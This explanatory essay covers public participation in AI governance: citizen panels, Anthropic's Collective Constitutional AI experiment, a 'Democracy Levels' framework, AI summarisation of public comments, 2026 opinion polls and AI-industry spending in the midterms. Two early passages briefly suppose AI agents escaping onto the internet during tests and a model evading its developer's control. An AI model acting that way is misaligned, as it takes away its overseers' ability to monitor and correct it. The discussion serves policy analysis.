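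Panels on AI have mostly dealt with less dangerous subjects. At a Community Forum held by Meta and Stanford University in October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI, and most accepted that a chatbot could use their past conversations as long as they were told. In early 2024, 60 people chosen by lot in Belgium spent three weekends discussing AI in Europe and made recommendations to their government. The panel came too late to influence the AI Act, which EU negotiators had agreed on in December 2023.

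Neither exercise tested whether lay people can judge the danger of a particular frontier model. They probably can't estimate the chance that a model will escape, and a balanced briefing would only tell them that experts disagree. But they could decide what to do given that disagreement. For example, engineers might tell a panel that stopping a test whenever agents reach the internet without permission would cause 200 false alarms for every real escape. Informed citizens can judge as well as anyone whether catching one escape is worth 200 needless interruptions. They would need accurate figures, though, and companies keep many of those secret. Jurors sometimes see confidential evidence under a court's protection, so a panel with legal backing might be able to see companies' confidential figures too.

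### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write principles for a language model. Anthropic already trained its models on a "constitution", a list of principles that its staff had chosen. For the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative of the country, used an online tool called Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed more than 1,000 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

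Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and it found two. For each statement it then calculates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares:

consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

The real formula adds a small correction for statements with few votes. Suppose three-quarters of participants belong to group 1. A statement with 95% support there and 30% in group 2 has 79% support overall but scores 0.29. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56. Polis ranks the second statement higher, although fewer people agree with it, because neither group rejects it.

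The researchers removed duplicates and turned the most widely accepted statements into instructions. "The AI should not be racist", for instance, would become an instruction to choose the less racist of two responses. During training, a model criticised and revised its own answers using these instructions. It then compared pairs of answers, and its choices supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning.

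About half of the public's principles overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic reported that in a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype, a model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than one trained on the company's constitution. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and language, and people rated them as equally helpful and harmless.

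The public's choices made a measurable difference with no obvious drawback. But the participants voted separately, without briefings or discussion, so the experiment shows little about informed judgment. Anthropic also could not have guaranteed that the model would follow a principle such as never evading its developer's control.

### How much power the participants have

In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues propose six "Democracy Levels" to describe how much power an authority, such as a company or a regulator, has given to a democratic process. They modelled the scale on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

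| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone | A company writes its model's rules |
| L1 | Gives advice that the authority interprets as it likes | Collective Constitutional AI, Meta's Community Forums, the Belgian panel |
| L2 | Produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | A panel writes a rule on releasing models, which the company may veto only on stated grounds |
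| L3 | Makes a decision that the authority can't veto | A binding referendum |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically under set conditions | A panel meets whenever a company wants to release a model above a certain capability |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | A system of elected and randomly chosen bodies that check one another |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment and Meta's forums at L1. Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a released model, but the company chose the clause itself. It could have reached L2 by deciding in advance what would justify rejecting a clause. The Belgian panel also belongs at L1 because it could only advise. South Korea's government had promised to respect its panel's decision but wasn't legally bound to, so that panel falls between L2 and L3.

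A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts that part of its work at L4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether outsiders can manipulate the process, and whether the authority can bind itself. They warn that giving a poor process more power can make its bad decisions binding.

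Two members of the team worked at Meta, and the framework is favorable to companies that share power voluntarily. Ovadya and colleagues accept that government action is crucial but argue that companies have better access to the facts, can act faster and operate across borders. These are good reasons to experiment inside companies, but a company that gives power away can usually take it back, as several did when they weakened their promises to pause development. A legislature could write an L4 process into law, with a panel that had to meet once a model reached a stated level in government tests.

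### What governments lack

In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Weinberg (2026) examines what governments would need in order to consult tens of thousands of people at once. Language models can sort and summarise comments from that many people. Weinberg thinks the technology is ready, but that governments lack the staff, purchasing rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks to supervise it.

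In Weinberg's account of how this goes wrong, an agency with few technical staff writes a loose specification, and the vendor interprets it generously. The contract contains accountability clauses that nobody can enforce, and the agency waives or barely uses its right to audit the software. No international standard exists for such tools, although elections have monitoring norms.

An unsupervised summary can easily lose a minority's views. In one of Weinberg's examples, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them raise its effects on an immigrant neighbourhood. A model might fold those comments into "community impact" or drop them. If an official checked the summary by reading 100 comments at random, the chance of seeing none of the 200 would be about

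0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Weinberg suggests showing participants how the software classified their comments and letting them correct the summary before it reaches decision-makers. That seems a better check than a small audit, because participants know what they wrote and can notice if their views are missing.

An accurate summary helps only if someone acts on it. Weinberg notes a common complaint that after citizens deliberate and make recommendations, the institution's response is unclear or absent. Congress could at least require an agency to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, much as Dahl wanted officials to explain any disagreement with his panels.

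### What the polls show

Polls reach more people than panels do, but respondents usually answer within seconds and without a briefing.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How important is it that the US establish guardrails for AI systems? | 74% very important, 17% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
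| AP-NORC, October 2026 | How important is it for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | 65% too little |

The questions are close paraphrases. The AP-NORC figures come from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), and the last row comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

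"Guardrails" could mean California's reporting duties, the FRONTIER Act's audits, a kill switch or a ban on AI companions for children. Someone who wants the government to test every model and someone who wants companies to publish a safety policy would both have said yes. The 91% figure also can't show how either would vote on preempting state laws. The question about independent standards is more useful because it includes a trade-off, and support was still 86%. But it leaves out who would write the standards, which tests they would require and what would happen to a company that failed.

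Poll questions that offer several options can reveal divisions within a majority. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options on the pace of AI development, 30% of respondents wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% wanted them to slow down. A supporter of a pause could truthfully report that 77% want to slow or stop AI development, while an opponent could say that 70% did not choose to stop it. The opponent's summary is closer to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

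Polls also give different impressions of how much people care about competing with China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of Quinnipiac respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China, while slightly under half of AP-NORC respondents called competing with China extremely or very important. Differences in the questions and answer scales probably explain much of the gap. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported safety standards that might slow development, so at least 55% (86 + 69 − 100) must have wanted both the standards and to stay ahead. The poll doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

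For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, asked voters to choose between policies. They picked mandatory safety and security standards whenever that was an option, and preempting state AI laws did worst. The institute has an interest in this result, so a pollster with no stake should repeat the questions. Even so, legislators can learn more from these questions than from one about guardrails in general. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* also asked about a specific duty, whether companies should "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems", and found support for it.

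Some attitudes barely moved during a dramatic summer. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 65% to 72%. If both polls had a margin of error of 3.5 points, the margin for the difference would be about

√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9 points

so the rise is probably real. People had firmer reasons for an opinion on data centres, since many blamed them for higher electricity bills.

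### Money and contests in the midterms

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the elections of November 3 through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the total at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. There were two rival networks:

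- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The networks fought hardest over New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, together nearly 30% of all the AI money. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could choose another candidate without rejecting Bores's position on AI.

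Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, Darline Graham, its largest spending on a competitive general election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan also reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

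Counts of winning candidates can make the spending look more effective than it was. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how a group can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. The main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. However, most of the money spent on losing races was meant to benefit crypto, including $64 million the industry spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

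### Whether elections disciplined anyone over AI

Voters can use an election to discipline a representative on AI policy only if they know what the representative did, have an alternative candidate who offers something different, and care enough to switch. Other politicians then have to notice why the representative lost.

Voters in 2026 had little basis for comparing candidates on AI. Most House members had not voted on a frontier AI bill, and the Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws barely distinguished one senator from another. Party affiliation was not much of a guide either, since few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI.

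*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Exit polls partly support this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one, and that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby and still voted Republican.

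The exit polls show that two opinions went together, not that one caused the other. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that most voters were exhausted and exasperated by President Trump. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost, including some whom the safety side supported. A bad year for Republicans explains that pattern more easily than a judgment on AI policy does.

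A study that followed the same voters before and after they learned a candidate's position on AI would give better evidence. If 3% of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin between the candidates would change by 6 percentage points, enough to decide a close race but not a safe seat.

The ballot measures are the clearest evidence that voters will act on AI, because each was about one concrete thing. But someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may have no view on how a company tests its models. Moving the data centre to another state would satisfy that voter without changing the risk of a break-in.

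Elections can also influence politicians before anyone votes. Claims Journal reported in October that many candidates from both parties were running against the expansion of AI. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of the backlash. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican are starting a House caucus on AI safety. Members give up very little by joining a caucus, so joining is a weak sign of what they will do when a bill comes up.

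Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, expects little from Congress. In a post quoted by Newsweek, he wrote, "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it". The midterms weaken his argument somewhat, because the industry's spending failed in several of its biggest contests. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, and a legislator who saw $8.1 million spent on defeating Bores may hesitate to write the next safety law. The safety side's money also came largely from an AI company, so its success would not have made Congress independent of the industry.

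A recorded vote on a specific bill would give voters a better basis for judging incumbents in 2028. Even if the FRONTIER Act were voted down, the record would show which members opposed outside audits and 72-hour incident reports, and challengers could ask them to explain their votes.
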